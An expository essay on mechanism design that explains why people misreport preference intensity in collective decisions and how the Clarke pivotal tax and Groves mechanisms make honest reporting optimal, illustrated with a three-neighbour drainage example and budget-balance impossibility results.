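# Getting people to reveal truthfully how strongly they care in collective decisions

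## Why strength of preference is hard to learn by asking

Preference revelation is the problem of getting the members of a group to report truthfully how much a shared decision matters to them. It arises whenever a group must choose one outcome for everybody and each member alone knows what that outcome is worth to them. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey accompanying that year's economics prize, gives the examples of farmers considering whether to pay for a common drainage system, grown siblings dividing the care of their parents, and countries dividing the cost of slowing global warming. The prize went to Leonid Hurwicz, who started the field of mechanism design, and to Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, who developed it. The field studies which rules lead to good collective outcomes when people hold private information and use it for their own ends.

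An ordinary ballot records which side a person is on but not how much they care. In Econlib's edition of *Simple Majority Voting*, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock call this a serious defect, because a man who passionately opposes a measure and a man who slightly favours it count the same, although both could gain if the first could offer the second something in exchange. If a vote instead asked people how strongly they feel and added up the answers, they would have a reason to misreport whenever their answers affected the decision or what they pay.

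### Putting a number on it

Preference intensity means how much an outcome matters to a person, and most of this theory measures it by the money they would give up for it. Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, put the question in its plainest form: which of two options do you prefer, and how much would you pay to have it instead of the other? Money gives everyone a common unit, and people can hand it over, which matters a great deal once a rule starts charging them. (It also measures wealth as well as intensity, since a rich person can offer more for the same amount of caring.)

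Adding up these amounts requires assuming what economists call quasi-linear utility, which means that a person's welfare is their value for the outcome plus any money they receive or minus any they pay, and that this value does not depend on their wealth. In a textbook from Open Book Publishers, a person's welfare from a yes-or-no project is v + t if the project goes ahead and t if it does not, where v is their value for the project and t is the money they receive (negative if they pay).

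Tideman and Tullock describe a voter who doesn't fit the assumption of quasi-linear utility. He would pay 22 dollars to get option B instead of C, and 32 dollars to get A instead of B, but only 50 dollars, not 54, to get A instead of C. After paying the first 22 he is poorer, so each dollar he has left matters more to him. Assuming quasi-linear utility means ignoring this 4-dollar gap, which seems harmless when the bill is small next to someone's income, but not when it could cost them their house.

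Given the assumption, the efficient decision is the outcome with the largest sum of all members' values, net of cost. The argument for using this sum is that money moves one for one between people, so those who gain from an outcome with a larger sum could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. The decision is efficient even if they never pay this compensation.

### Three neighbours and a drain

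Ada, Ben and Cora share a lane that floods. A drain would cost 300 dollars, and by custom they split such costs equally, so each would owe 100. A person's net value is what the drain is worth to them minus that fixed share, and it can be negative.

| | Value of the drain | Share of the cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 250 | 100 | +150 |
| Ben | 60 | 100 | −40 |
| Cora | 50 | 100 | −50 |
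| Total | 360 | 300 | +60 |

Person i's net value is wᵢ = vᵢ − c/n, where vᵢ is the value they place on the project, c is its cost and n is the number of people. Building is efficient when the wᵢ add up to more than zero. Because the cost shares add up to c, this is the same as the vᵢ adding up to more than c. Here the wᵢ add up to +60, so the neighbours should build the drain, but a show of hands would reject it two to one.

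The vote goes wrong because a majority follows the person in the middle (Ben, at −40), while efficiency depends on the average (+20). Tideman and Tullock credit Howard Bowen, writing in 1943, with showing that majority rule is efficient when intensities are symmetric, in which case the middle and the average fall on the same side. The standard case where they fall on opposite sides is one person with a lot at stake against several with a little.

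The drain need not leave Ben and Cora worse off. Someone who knew all three values could charge Ada 210, Ben 50 and Cora 40, and everyone would be better off than with a flooded lane. Spiegel starts *Clarke-Groves mechanisms for optimal provision of public goods* from the same observation, that if everyone's preferences are common knowledge, a benevolent decision-maker can pick the right project and a set of contributions that leaves everyone better off. On the lane, nobody has that knowledge, and the obvious way to get it is to ask.

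### When the answer sets the bill

Suppose the neighbours agree to build if their reported values reach 300, and to charge each person what they reported. This gives each of them a reason to under-report, even though it seems fair that those who benefit more pay more. If Ada and Cora report honestly, their 250 and 50 already cover the cost, so Ben can report zero, pay nothing and enjoy a drain worth 60 to him. Cora can reason the same way. Ada cannot report zero and still get the drain, but she can report 190 and expect the total to reach 300 if the others are honest. If all three do this, the reports total 190, the drain does not get built, and the group loses the 60 it stood to gain.

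Scaling the bills down to total exactly 300 changes little, because Ben would pay 50 if he reported honestly and still nothing if he reported zero.

The drain is a small example of a public good, something that one person can use without keeping others from using it. Paul Samuelson made the general argument about such goods in 1954, in a passage that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences quotes: "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". He meant that people would show less interest than they really have. Groves and Ledyard (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, noted that this idea had become conventional wisdom, known as the free-rider problem. They analyze two tax schemes for goods that a government can buy in any quantity. In the first, each resident orders an amount, pays for their own order and enjoys the total. Each resident weighs the full cost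 of another unit against their own benefit alone, and so orders too little. In the second, residents state what they would pay for one more unit, the government buys until the stated amounts just cover the price, and everyone pays at the rate they stated. This scheme would be efficient if residents were honest, but self-interested residents generally make false statements, and the government again buys too little. Battiston (2011), in *Clarke taxes*, describes the extreme case, in which a citizen claims to get no benefit, pays nothing and still uses whatever the others fund.

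Paying by report can sometimes get the drain built. If the neighbours knew one another's values, they could settle on reports of, say, 220, 45 and 35. These add up to 300, everybody gains, and nobody could do better by changing only their own report, since a lower one would lose them the drain and a higher one would cost them money for nothing. But they don't know one another's values, so each has to guess how low a report they can give before the project collapses, and sometimes they guess wrong.

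### When the bill is fixed

The other approach is to make each person's bill independent of their answer. Everyone owes 100 if the drain goes ahead, and the neighbours build it if their reported net values add up to more than zero. Nobody can now save money by pretending not to care, but people can still gain by misreporting their values.

If Ben honestly reports −40, the total is +60, the drain is installed, and he is 40 worse off. If he reports −1,000 instead, the total is −900 and the drain is rejected. He faces no penalty for lying, and any report below −100 would have had the same effect. If Ada expects this, she can report +10,000. Capping the reports doesn't solve the problem. If they must stay between −1,000 and +1,000, everyone with an opinion has reason to report one of the limits. The total is then −1,000, and the decision is the same as under a majority vote.

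Spiegel shows that the same thing happens when the question is how much to build. In his formulas, each unit costs 1 and a person with taste θ gets θG − G²/2 from G units, so an extra unit is worth θ − G to them. Suppose two people with tastes 3 and 2 split the cost equally, and the amount built is the efficient one for the tastes they report. If both are honest, that amount is 2 units, where their marginal values add up to the price: (3 − G) + (2 − G) = 1. But each person pays only half the price. The person with taste 3 would therefore like 2.5 units, and can get them by claiming a taste of 4 if the other is honest. The person with taste 2 would like 1.5, and can get that by claiming 1 if the other is honest. The reported tastes would have to add up to 6 to satisfy the first person and 4 to satisfy the second, so at any pair of reports at least one of them would want to change theirs. Spiegel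 finds that, under equal division, honesty is each person's best reply to honesty only if their tastes are identical.

Tideman and Tullock reject compensating the losers, because a person who expects compensation for a loss will report a bigger loss. Ada gains 150 from the drain, so she could pay Ben 40 and Cora 50 for their losses and keep 60. But if Ben claims to lose 90, the reported total is still positive, at 10, so the drain still goes in and he collects 90 for a loss of 40.

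When Ben blocks the drain by reporting −1,000, he is pivotal, meaning that his report changes the group's decision. He saves himself 40, but the other two lose a net 100, because Ada forgoes a gain of 150 and Cora avoids a loss of 50. Ben bears none of that loss. Under the pay-what-you-report rule, his payment depends on the number he reports, even when that number changes nothing for anyone else. Neither rule charges him for the effect of his report on other people, which the pivotal tax is meant to do.

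### Mechanisms and two standards of honesty

Both of these rules are mechanisms. In collective decisions, a mechanism is a rule that turns people's reports into a decision and, where allowed, payments. In Hurwicz's broader 1960 definition, a mechanism is a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. Auctions and elections fit this definition, and so does haggling if it follows set rules. A direct mechanism is one in which each participant's only message is a report of their own private information (here, a value).

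To predict what a mechanism will do, economists look for an equilibrium. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account for general readers, defines this as a set of messages, one from each participant, in which each message is the sender's best choice given the others' messages. To predict whether people will be honest, then, economists ask whether honest reports form an equilibrium, which they can do in a strong or a weak sense.

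The strong standard is strategyproofness, also called dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. A mechanism is strategyproof if honest reporting is best for each person, whatever the others report. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof. Ben opposes the drain, for example, and voting yes could never make him better off, however Ada and Cora vote. Strategyproofness is easy to achieve if nothing else is required, since a rule that ignores the reports and flips a coin is also strategyproof.

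The weak standard is truthfulness in expectation, or Bayesian incentive compatibility. It requires honest reporting to be each person's best choice on average, provided that the others are honest and that each person's beliefs about them are correct. Theorists usually assume that these beliefs come from a common prior, a probability distribution of people's values that the designer and all members share.

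A small example shows how the two standards differ. Dana wants a streetlight, which the city will install for free, but Eli objects because his bedroom faces the spot. Her gain from the light is either 20 or 100, and his loss is either 10 or 60. Each knows their own figure and knows that the other's two possible figures are equally likely. The city installs the light if Dana's reported gain exceeds Eli's reported loss. Eli pays a fee of 8 whenever he reports a loss of 60, and Dana pays 20 whenever she reports a gain of 100.

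Suppose Eli's true loss is 10. If he reports 10, the light always goes up and he loses 10. If he claims 60, the light goes up only half the time, so he expects to lose 5 plus the fee of 8, or 13 in total. If his true loss is 60 instead, he expects to lose 30 plus the fee, or 38, by reporting it truthfully, and he would lose 60 by claiming 10. He does better by telling the truth in both cases, and similar sums hold for Dana, so the rule is truthful in expectation.

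The mechanism is not strategyproof, because Eli can do better by lying if he knows Dana's gain. If his loss is 10 and he learns that her gain is only 20, he should claim 60, which stops the light for a fee of 8 and saves him 2. If his loss is 60 and he learns that her gain is 100, telling the truth costs him 8 without stopping the light, so he should claim 10. Even without knowing her gain, an Eli whose loss is 10 does better by lying if he believes the chance that her gain is 20 is above four in five. The weaker standard gives a designer more options, but it makes honesty depend on what people believe about each other.

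### Why it is enough to study honest reports

Real institutions rarely ask people for their values outright, and people who face a badly designed rule do not answer truthfully. Even so, a theory can consider only direct mechanisms with honest reports without missing any outcome that other rules could reach in equilibrium. This result, the revelation principle, covers rules with several rounds of bidding and rules that correct for expected exaggeration.

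The proof is short, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives a version of it. In any equilibrium of any mechanism, a person with private value t sends some message m(t). A new mechanism can have people report their values, work out the message that someone with each reported value would have sent, and apply the old rule to those messages. A person with value t who reports some other value s then gets what m(s) would have brought them under the old rule. But they could have sent m(s) under the old rule and preferred m(t), so they now have no reason to report anything but t, and the outcome is the same as before. For instance, if people used to understate their values by a fifth, they can now report their true values, and the new mechanism reduces them by a fifth before applying the old rule.

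Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973. Myerson and others later extended it to equilibria that rest on beliefs about others, so it covers both standards of honesty. Researchers use it mainly to prove limits, because if no honest direct mechanism can reach a goal, no rule of any kind can reach it in equilibrium. Making a rule honest in this way does not improve its outcome, so if the drain fails under the original rule, it also fails under the honest version. The principle also does not guarantee that the honest equilibrium is the only one, and people could settle into a worse one.

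### Four things to want at once

A group that asks its members how much they care wants efficient decisions and answers that are honest by one of the two standards. It also has two goals about money.

One is budget balance, which means that payments among the members sum to zero, so no money enters or leaves the group. The 300 dollars for the drain is already counted in the net values, so budget balance concerns only payments beyond that. If a rule gets the drain built but makes Ada give 30 dollars to a stranger, the neighbours lose half of the 60 dollars they gained by deciding well. If a rule needs money from outside, somebody has to be willing to provide it.

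The other requirement is voluntary participation, which means that no member, knowing their own value, expects to be worse off than if the project were dropped and nobody paid. Building the drain and splitting the cost equally, with no further payments, is efficient, but it would leave Ben and Cora worse off than if it were dropped.

If one of the four requirements is given up, the other three are easy to meet. Suppose the neighbours keep equal shares and build only if all three agree. Each then has good reason to vote honestly, no money is lost, and nobody can end up worse off than with no drain, but the drain doesn't get built. Majority rule with equal shares also leaves it unbuilt here, and it protects people less. If Cora had valued the drain at 110, she and Ada would have outvoted Ben, and he would have paid 100 for something worth 60 to him.

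## Charging people for the effect of their report on others

When everyone's bill was fixed, Ben could block the drain at no cost to himself. The pivotal tax, also called the Clarke tax after the economist Edward Clarke, makes each person pay for the loss that their report causes the others. It works in four steps:

1. Each person reports a net value for every option.
2. The group chooses the option with the largest sum.
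3. For each person in turn, the group works out which option would have had the largest sum without that person's report.
4. If the answer is a different option, the person is pivotal. They pay the difference between what that option was worth to the others and what the chosen option is worth to them, going by the others' own reports. Anyone who is not pivotal pays no tax.

On the lane, having no drain counts as zero for everyone. If all three neighbours are honest, the results are as follows.

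| | Report | Sum of the other two | Choice without this person | Tax | Gain or loss after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | +150 | −90 | no drain | 90 | +60 |
| Ben | −40 | +100 | drain | 0 | −40 |
| Cora | −50 | +110 | drain | 0 | −50 |

Without Ada, the other two would leave the lane as it is. Her report gets the drain built, which leaves them a combined 90 dollars worse off, so she pays a tax of 90 and keeps 60 of her gain of 150. Including her share of the building cost, she spends 190 on a drain worth 250 to her. Ben and Cora pay no tax, because the drain goes ahead with or without either of them. Returning the 90 dollars to the neighbours would give them new reasons to misreport, but losing it would more than wipe out the 60 that the three neighbours together gain from building the drain.

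### What a false report would cost

Suppose Ben again blocks the drain by reporting −1,000. This time he has to pay the 100 that the other two would have gained. He would have lost only 40 if he had been honest, so he ends up 60 worse off. If he exaggerates less and reports −90, the total is still +10, so the drain goes ahead and his tax is zero, just as if he had been honest.

Ada gains nothing by understating her value. If she reports 100 instead of 150, the drain goes ahead and she still pays 90, because her tax depends only on what Ben and Cora reported. If she reports 80, the total is −10, the drain isn't built, and she loses the net gain of 60 she would have had from reporting truthfully. Overstating doesn't help her either. A report of 10,000 leaves her tax at 90, and if the drain were worth only 70 to her after her share of the cost, exaggerating to get it would leave her 20 worse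 off.

Other people's reports set the price of changing the decision, and a person's own report determines only whether they pay it. Ada can have the drain for 90, Ben can stop it for 100, and Cora can stop it for 110. Tideman and Tullock describe this as an "entitlement to the consequence of one's abstention": you pay no tax if the decision is the same as it would have been without you, and you pay to change it. They admit that this can be harsh. If a town proposed to demolish one person's house to make a park, and the others reported a gain larger than the occupant's loss, the occupant would lose the house. Majority rule carries the same danger, and they expect people to guard against it with constitutional limits, such as allowing these proposals only if they include reasonable compensation.

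Auctions can use the same calculation. William Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) proposed an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms* (Narahari, 2012) gives an example with bids of 20, 15, 12, 10 and 6. Without the winner, the item would have gone to someone who values it at 15, so the others lose 15 in value because the winner took part, and the winner pays that amount. If there are three identical items and each bidder wants one, the top three bidders each pay 10, the highest losing bid.

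Honesty is always a best report under the pivotal tax, but it is often not the only one, since any report above 90 serves Ada equally well. Apt and Estévez-Fernández (2008), in *Sequential pivotal mechanisms for public project problems*, show what people can do with this freedom when they report in turn and hear the earlier reports. Their project has equal cost shares, like the drain, and nobody's value for it can be below zero or above the full cost. If Ada has reported that the drain is worth 250 to her, Ben can see that her 250 and his own 60 already cover the 300. He can then claim that it is worth 300 to him, and Cora can do the same. Neither of them loses anything, since the drain was coming anyway and they still pay no tax. But Ada is no longer pivotal, so her tax disappears. The pivotal tax gives Ben and Cora no reason to do her this favour and no reason to refuse. (People who agree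 on their reports beforehand can use the same slack to help themselves.)

The tax also shares a weakness with ordinary voting. In a large group, one report very rarely changes the decision, so people may reasonably conclude that reporting isn't worth the trouble. Those who do report gain nothing by lying about what a project is worth to them, but they also gain very little by finding out, so Tideman and Tullock expect many ill-informed answers.

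### More options, and choosing how much

The same four steps work with any number of options. Tideman and Tullock give an example with three voters. The figures show how many dollars each voter would pay to have a given option instead of their least favourite.

| | A | B | C | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 40 | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 80 | 70 | |

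Majority voting produces a cycle here, because two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Adding up the amounts can produce a tie but never a cycle, and A wins with 90. Without voter 1, the others would have chosen C, which is worth 70 to them. They get only 40 from A, so voter 1 pays the difference of 30. Voter 3 also pays 30, because without voter 3 the others would have chosen B, worth 80 to them, instead of A, worth 50.

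With three options, a lie can lead to a new outcome, but the liar still doesn't gain from it. If voter 1 reports only 25 for A and leaves his other figures alone, B wins with 80. B is worth 20 to him. The others get 60 from B and could have had 70 from C, so he pays 10 and is left with 10, instead of the 20 he would have had by reporting truthfully.

Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, had started from the harder case of a good that a group can buy in any quantity. In his scheme, society first assigns each person a share of the price of every unit. Then everyone states how much they would pay for each successive unit, and the group buys until the stated amounts just add up to the price. Each person's bill has two parts:

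- The fixed charge is their assigned share of the quantity that the group would have bought if they had stated nothing. For this calculation, Clarke treats a silent person as willing to pay exactly their assigned share.
- The variable charge covers the difference between that quantity and the one actually bought. For each extra unit, the person pays its price minus what the others said they would pay for it. If the group buys less because of their report, the variable charge is negative and usually works as a refund.

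Nobody can change their own fixed charge, and the variable charge makes each person pay the full cost to the others of buying more or less.

In Spiegel's example, two people with tastes of 3 and 2 split a price of 1 per unit equally. The person with the stronger taste could raise the quantity from the efficient 2 units to 2.5 by claiming a taste of 4, which would leave her 0.125 better off. Under Clarke's scheme, she instead pays a fixed charge of 0.75, which is half the price of the 1.5 units that the other person would choose at half price. For the units from 1.5 to 2, she also pays the price minus the other person's value, or 1 − (2 − G) = G − 1 per unit at quantity G. This adds 0.375 and brings her bill to 1.125. Claiming a taste of 4 would add 0.625 to that bill for an extra half unit worth only 0.375 to her, leaving her 0.25 worse off.

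The other person also pays 1.125, made up of a fixed charge of 1.25 and a refund of 0.125. Together they pay 2.25 for 2 units that cost 2. Clarke notes that the contributions always cover the cost, and exceed it unless everyone's assigned share matches what they would pay for the last unit.

### The Groves formula

The pivotal tax belongs to a large family of rules, and one short proof shows that all of them are strategyproof. Let wᵢ(x) be person i's true net value for outcome x, let rᵢ(x) be the value they report, and let x* be the outcome with the largest sum of reports. In a Groves mechanism, named after the economist Theodore Groves, the group chooses x* and person i receives

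tᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x*) − hᵢ.

The sum is the total value that everyone except i reported for the chosen outcome. The term hᵢ can be any amount that does not depend on i's own report, though it can depend on the others' reports. If tᵢ is negative, i pays.

The proof starts from what person i ends up with, which is the true value of the outcome plus the money:

wᵢ(x*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x*) − hᵢ.

Person i cannot change hᵢ or the others' reports, so i can affect this total only by changing which outcome the group chooses. The best outcome for i is therefore the one with the largest wᵢ(x) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x). The group picks the outcome with the largest rᵢ(x) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x). If i reports honestly, rᵢ equals wᵢ and the two expressions are the same, so the group picks the outcome that is best for i. No other report can do better, even if everyone else is lying. *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms* (Jackson, Leyton-Brown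 and Shoham) teaches the proof in this form. The proof depends on quasi-linear utility, since it adds a person's money to their value for the outcome as if both were measured in the same units.

The simplest member of the family sets every hᵢ to zero. On the lane, Ada would then pay 90, Ben would receive 100 and Cora would receive 110. Each of them would end up with 60 (150 − 90 for Ada, −40 + 100 for Ben and −50 + 110 for Cora), which is the group's total gain from the drain. Because each neighbour receives the full total, none of them wants to lower it. But the neighbours need 120 dollars from outside to fund these payments.

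Clarke's tax sets hᵢ to the most that the others could have had, by their own reports, if they had decided without person i:

hᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x).

For Ada this is 0, because Ben and Cora would rather have no drain. For Ben it is 100 and for Cora 110. Subtracting these amounts gives the same taxes as before: 90, 0 and 0. With this choice of hᵢ nobody ever receives money, because the chosen outcome cannot be worth more to the others than the one they would have picked themselves. The scheme therefore never needs a subsidy.

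Many economists call the whole family Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanisms, but Jackson and colleagues point out that others use the name only for the pivotal tax.

### Who found what

Vickrey came first, in a 1961 paper that dealt with private goods and didn't discuss public ones. In it, a public agency markets a standard commodity and wants traders to reveal their true supply and demand. By Tideman and Tullock's account, Vickrey showed that the agency could get them to do this by paying each trader the net gain that their reported schedule brought to everyone else in the market. He also saw that the agency would run a deficit.

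Clarke, who did not know of Vickrey's paper, applied the idea to public goods and chose charges that always cover the cost. Economists largely ignored his work. Tideman and Tullock attribute this partly to how strange the idea looked to anyone trained in welfare economics and partly to Clarke's "difficult writing style".

Groves (1973) came to the subject from the theory of organisations. *Incentives in Teams* considers a conglomerate whose head depends on information from the managers of semi-independent units, and it gives pay rules that lead the managers to communicate accurately and decide as if they were one team. Milgrom (2012), in *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves Mechanisms*, presents Groves's work and Clarke's as a study of public projects, which fits the mathematics better than the original setting. The mathematics covers any choice from a finite set of options, including who gets which item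 in an auction. According to Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, Clarke proved that honesty is best whatever the others report for the case where a single number describes each person's preferences, and Groves and Martin Loeb proved it in general in 1975.

Tideman and Tullock, who neither discovered the mechanism nor claimed to, recognised in their 1976 paper that the three authors had found versions of one idea. They explained it clearly for a choice between two options, extended it to more than two, and set out its weaknesses.

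### Why no other payments work

The Groves family leaves the designer free to choose hᵢ. In 1977 Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that if people's values could be anything at all, every strategyproof rule that always makes the efficient decision is a Groves mechanism, so no other kind of payment can make people honest and keep the decision efficient. They also proved this for values that can be any continuous function of the outcome.

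The lane example shows why. Suppose Ben's and Cora's reports are fixed at −40 and −50. If two of Ada's possible reports led to the same decision but different bills, she would always give the one with the cheaper bill, whether or not it was true. So a strategyproof rule can give her only two possible bills, one if the drain goes ahead and one if it doesn't. Efficiency requires the decision to change when her net value passes 90.

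If the difference between the two bills is 70 and the drain's true net value to Ada is 80, she will claim 100 to get it, and gain 10. If the difference is 110 and her true value is 100, she will claim 80 to stop it, and save 10. Only a difference of 90 makes her honest whatever her true value is. The rule can still raise or lower both bills by the same amount, which is all that hᵢ does. The same reasoning applies to Ben and Cora, and to any other set of reports, so the payments must follow the Groves formula.

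This argument assumes that Ada's net value could be any number near 90. If everyone knew it was either 50 or 150, any difference between 50 and 150 would lead her to report truthfully, and many other payments would work. Green and Laffont had assumed that values could be anything, so Holmström asked whether narrower assumptions would allow other rules. Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no satisfactory rule exists for combining rankings was a precedent, since it fails when the possible rankings are suitably restricted.

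Holmström found that the usual restrictions don't help. His theorem covers any set of possible preferences that is smoothly connected, meaning that one can gradually change any value function in the set into any other without leaving the set. This includes every convex set, in which any weighted average of two possible value functions is also possible. The set of all continuous functions is convex, as are the set of all concave ones, for which each extra unit is worth no more than the one before, and the much smaller set of concave quadratic functions, which includes Spiegel's example.

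In his proof, he follows a person's value function along such a path to see whether hᵢ could change. Because the decision is efficient, honesty must maximise the sum of everyone's values. For the rule to be strategyproof, honesty must also maximise that sum plus any extra payment hᵢ that depends on the person's own report. Near its maximum the sum is almost flat, so a very small lie barely lowers it. If hᵢ rose or fell along the path, a small lie in the direction that raises it would leave the person better off. So hᵢ must be constant along the whole path, as it is in a Groves mechanism.

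The proof also shows where an exception could occur. Holmström constructs an example in which one person's value function has a kink at the best decision. The sum then drops steeply on either side of the truth, so even a tiny lie would leave the person noticeably worse off, and he can add a small payment that rises with the person's report without tempting them to lie. Gaps between the possible values have a similar effect. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) gives examples of natural constraints on people's values that leave such gaps, and uses a more general version of the Groves formula to derive the efficient rule that collects the most money in these cases. Still, Holmström thought the exceptions too special to matter in practice. He wrote of his theorem that "the result is a negative one", because restricting people's preferences does not usually lead to rules with better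 properties.

### Which decisions can go with honest reports

Green, Laffont and Holmström all took the efficient decision as given and asked what payments could support it. A group might instead want some other decision rule, such as one that protects whoever would be worst off. In 1979 Kevin Roberts worked out which decision rules any payments at all could make strategyproof. He assumed that there are at least three outcomes, that each of them can win, and that people's values are unrestricted. Under these conditions, the only possible rules are those that choose the outcome with the largest value of

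Σᵢ kᵢ rᵢ(x) + C(x).

Here each kᵢ is a fixed, non-negative weight for person i, and at least one weight is positive. C(x) is a fixed bonus for outcome x, which can be negative. Economists call such a rule an affine maximiser. The efficient rule gives everyone the same weight and has no bonuses. A dictatorship puts all the weight on one person.

In the example with three voters, a bonus of 25 for option C would make it win with 95. If voter 2 counts double instead, the totals become 90 for A, 140 for B and 90 for C, and B wins. The pivotal tax needs only a small correction in this case. Without voter 2, the others would have had 90 from A, and they get 20 from B, so the loss is 70. But each of voter 2's dollars counts as two, so the tax is 70 divided by 2, or 35. Voter 2 gains 60 from the decision, pays 35, and has no reason to lie. In general, a person with a positive weight receives

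tᵢ = (1/kᵢ) [Σⱼ≠ᵢ kⱼ rⱼ(x*) + C(x*)] − hᵢ,

and the earlier proof works as before.

Under Roberts's theorem, a designer can decide in advance to favour certain people or outcomes, but the weights and bonuses must stay the same whatever people report. This rules out giving more weight to whoever turns out to have the most to lose, or always choosing the outcome in which the worst-off person does best.

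With only two outcomes, many more rules are strategyproof, including majority vote and a rule that requires everyone's agreement, though neither maximises a weighted sum. The decision is then a single yes or no, and it is enough that a person's higher net value for the drain never turns a yes into a no. Limits on people's values can also make more rules strategyproof. Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky, in *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains*, extend Roberts's result to some restricted sets of values, but with a broader class of rules that they call lexicographic affine maximisers.

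### Defects that no redesign removes

The uniqueness theorems make impossibility results much easier to prove. To show that every efficient strategyproof rule has some defect, one only has to show that the Groves formula has it for every choice of hᵢ. By the revelation principle, the same limits then apply to rules under which nobody reports a value.

No efficient strategyproof rule can match compensation to the loss a person reports, even though it seems fair to pay Ben 40 dollars if the drain costs him 40 and 4 dollars if it costs him 4. When the drain goes ahead, the formula gives him 100 − hᵢ, and neither part depends on his own report. A designer can pay him some amount, even exactly 40 dollars, but only if that figure is fixed in advance or comes from Ada's and Cora's reports. He would then get the same amount if the drain cost him almost nothing.

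The drawback Holmström singled out is that the payments need not sum to zero. His theorem rules out a tax that fixes this and keeps everything else, so anyone who dislikes it has to accept decisions that are sometimes inefficient, find a group whose possible values are unusually restricted, or settle for truthfulness in expectation, a weaker form of honesty. Holmström notes that even under this weaker standard, the payments must equal those of a Groves mechanism on average if people's values are suitably independent.

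## Why the tax revenue cannot simply be returned

If the 90 dollars that Ada pays were split equally among the neighbours, Ben could gain by exaggerating his loss. Each neighbour would get 30 back, and together they would keep the full 60 that they gain from the drain. But if Ben reported −90 instead of −40, the total would still be positive, at +10, so the drain would go ahead and he would still owe no tax. Ada's tax would rise to 140, because Ben and Cora would now seem to lose 140 between them, and Ben's share would rise from 30 to about 47.

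Cora can reason the same way. If she and Ben both report −90, the total falls to −30 and the neighbours don't build the drain. Ben and Cora are then both pivotal, and each pays 60 and gets 40 back, for a net payment of 20. Ada receives 40 dollars but doesn't get the drain, and the group misses out on the 60 it would have gained by building it.

Equal sharing fails because Ben's refund depends on Ada's tax, which depends on Ben's report. In the Groves formula, any refund to Ben must be part of his hᵢ, which can depend only on what Ada and Cora report. A flat refund of 30 dollars each would satisfy this condition. But if the drain cost Ben only 20 dollars instead of 40, Ada's tax would be 70, and the neighbours would have to find another 20 to pay for the refunds.

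### Why no choice of payments balances

Suppose two people have net values v₁ and v₂ for a project. Under a Groves mechanism, person 1 receives v₂ − h₁(v₂) if the project goes ahead and −h₁(v₂) if it does not, and the same holds for person 2 with the numbers swapped. These payments sum to zero in every case only if

max(0, v₁ + v₂) = h₁(v₂) + h₂(v₁).

So the left side would have to split into one part that depends only on v₁ and another that depends only on v₂. To see that it can't, let each value be either +1 or −1:

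- If both are +1, then h₁(1) + h₂(1) = 2.
- If both are −1, then h₁(−1) + h₂(−1) = 0.
- If only person 1 is in favour, then h₁(−1) + h₂(1) = 0.
- If only person 2 is in favour, then h₁(1) + h₂(−1) = 0.

The first two lines add up to 2 and the last two add up to 0, but both sums contain the same four terms. No choice of h₁ and h₂ can satisfy all four lines.

If +1 and −1 were the only possible values, the two people could do without a Groves mechanism and simply build whenever both say yes. That rule is efficient, gives neither person a reason to lie, and needs no payments. The proof matters when values can also lie anywhere in between, because by Green and Laffont's uniqueness theorem, only Groves payments then make honesty the best strategy under an efficient rule.

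The same argument works for n people. Balance then requires the sum of all the hᵢ to equal (n − 1) times the largest sum of values. Suppose each person's value is either +1 or −(n − 1), so that the project has a positive total only if everyone favours it, and that total is n. We add the balance equations for all cases with an even number of opponents and subtract those for all cases with an odd number. Switching person i's value moves a case from one group to the other without changing hᵢ, so every hᵢ cancels and their side of the equation is zero. The other side is n(n − 1), which is not zero, so the budget cannot balance in every case.

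Apt, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms*, credit Green and Laffont's 1977 paper with the general theorem that no rule is efficient, strategyproof and budget balanced if people's values can vary widely enough. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, requires only that honesty be best on average, but for every distribution from which people's values might be independently drawn. He proves that, with more than two people, a rule that meets this weaker requirement and treats everyone alike still cannot be both efficient and budget balanced.

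His argument works on the lane if the drain might be worth 0, 50 or 275 to each neighbour. The payments here include the 300 for building it. If the other two neighbours both value the drain at 275, a neighbour's own report cannot change the decision, so it cannot change their bill either. When all three value it at 275, each pays 100, because the rule treats everyone alike and has to raise exactly 300. Someone who gets nothing from the drain must therefore also pay 100 when the other two value it at 275. Now suppose that one of the other two values it at 275 and the other at 0. A neighbour who values it at 50 can stop the drain and pay nothing by claiming 0, so the rule cannot charge them more than 50. A neighbour who values it at 275 could claim 50 and still get the drain, so the rule cannot charge them more than 50 either. When two neighbours value the drain at 275 and the third at 0,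 the payments therefore total at most 50 + 50 + 100 = 200, which doesn't cover the cost.

Groves and Martin Loeb found one exception in 1975, which Drexl and Kleiner (2018) mention in *Why Voting?*. The revenue can be returned when at least three people are choosing a quantity and all have quadratic values, as in Spiegel's example. Suppose three people split the price equally, and that after paying their share person i gets aᵢG − G²/2 from G units, so aᵢ is the amount they would most like. The efficient amount is the average of the three aᵢ, and the largest sum of net values is (a₁ + a₂ + a₃)²/6. Multiplying out the square gives terms such as a₁² and 2a₁a₂, none of which involves all three people. The designer can put each term into the hᵢ of somebody it doesn't involve, and the payments balance. With only two people, the term 2a₁a₂ involves both of them, so it can't go into either person's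 hᵢ.

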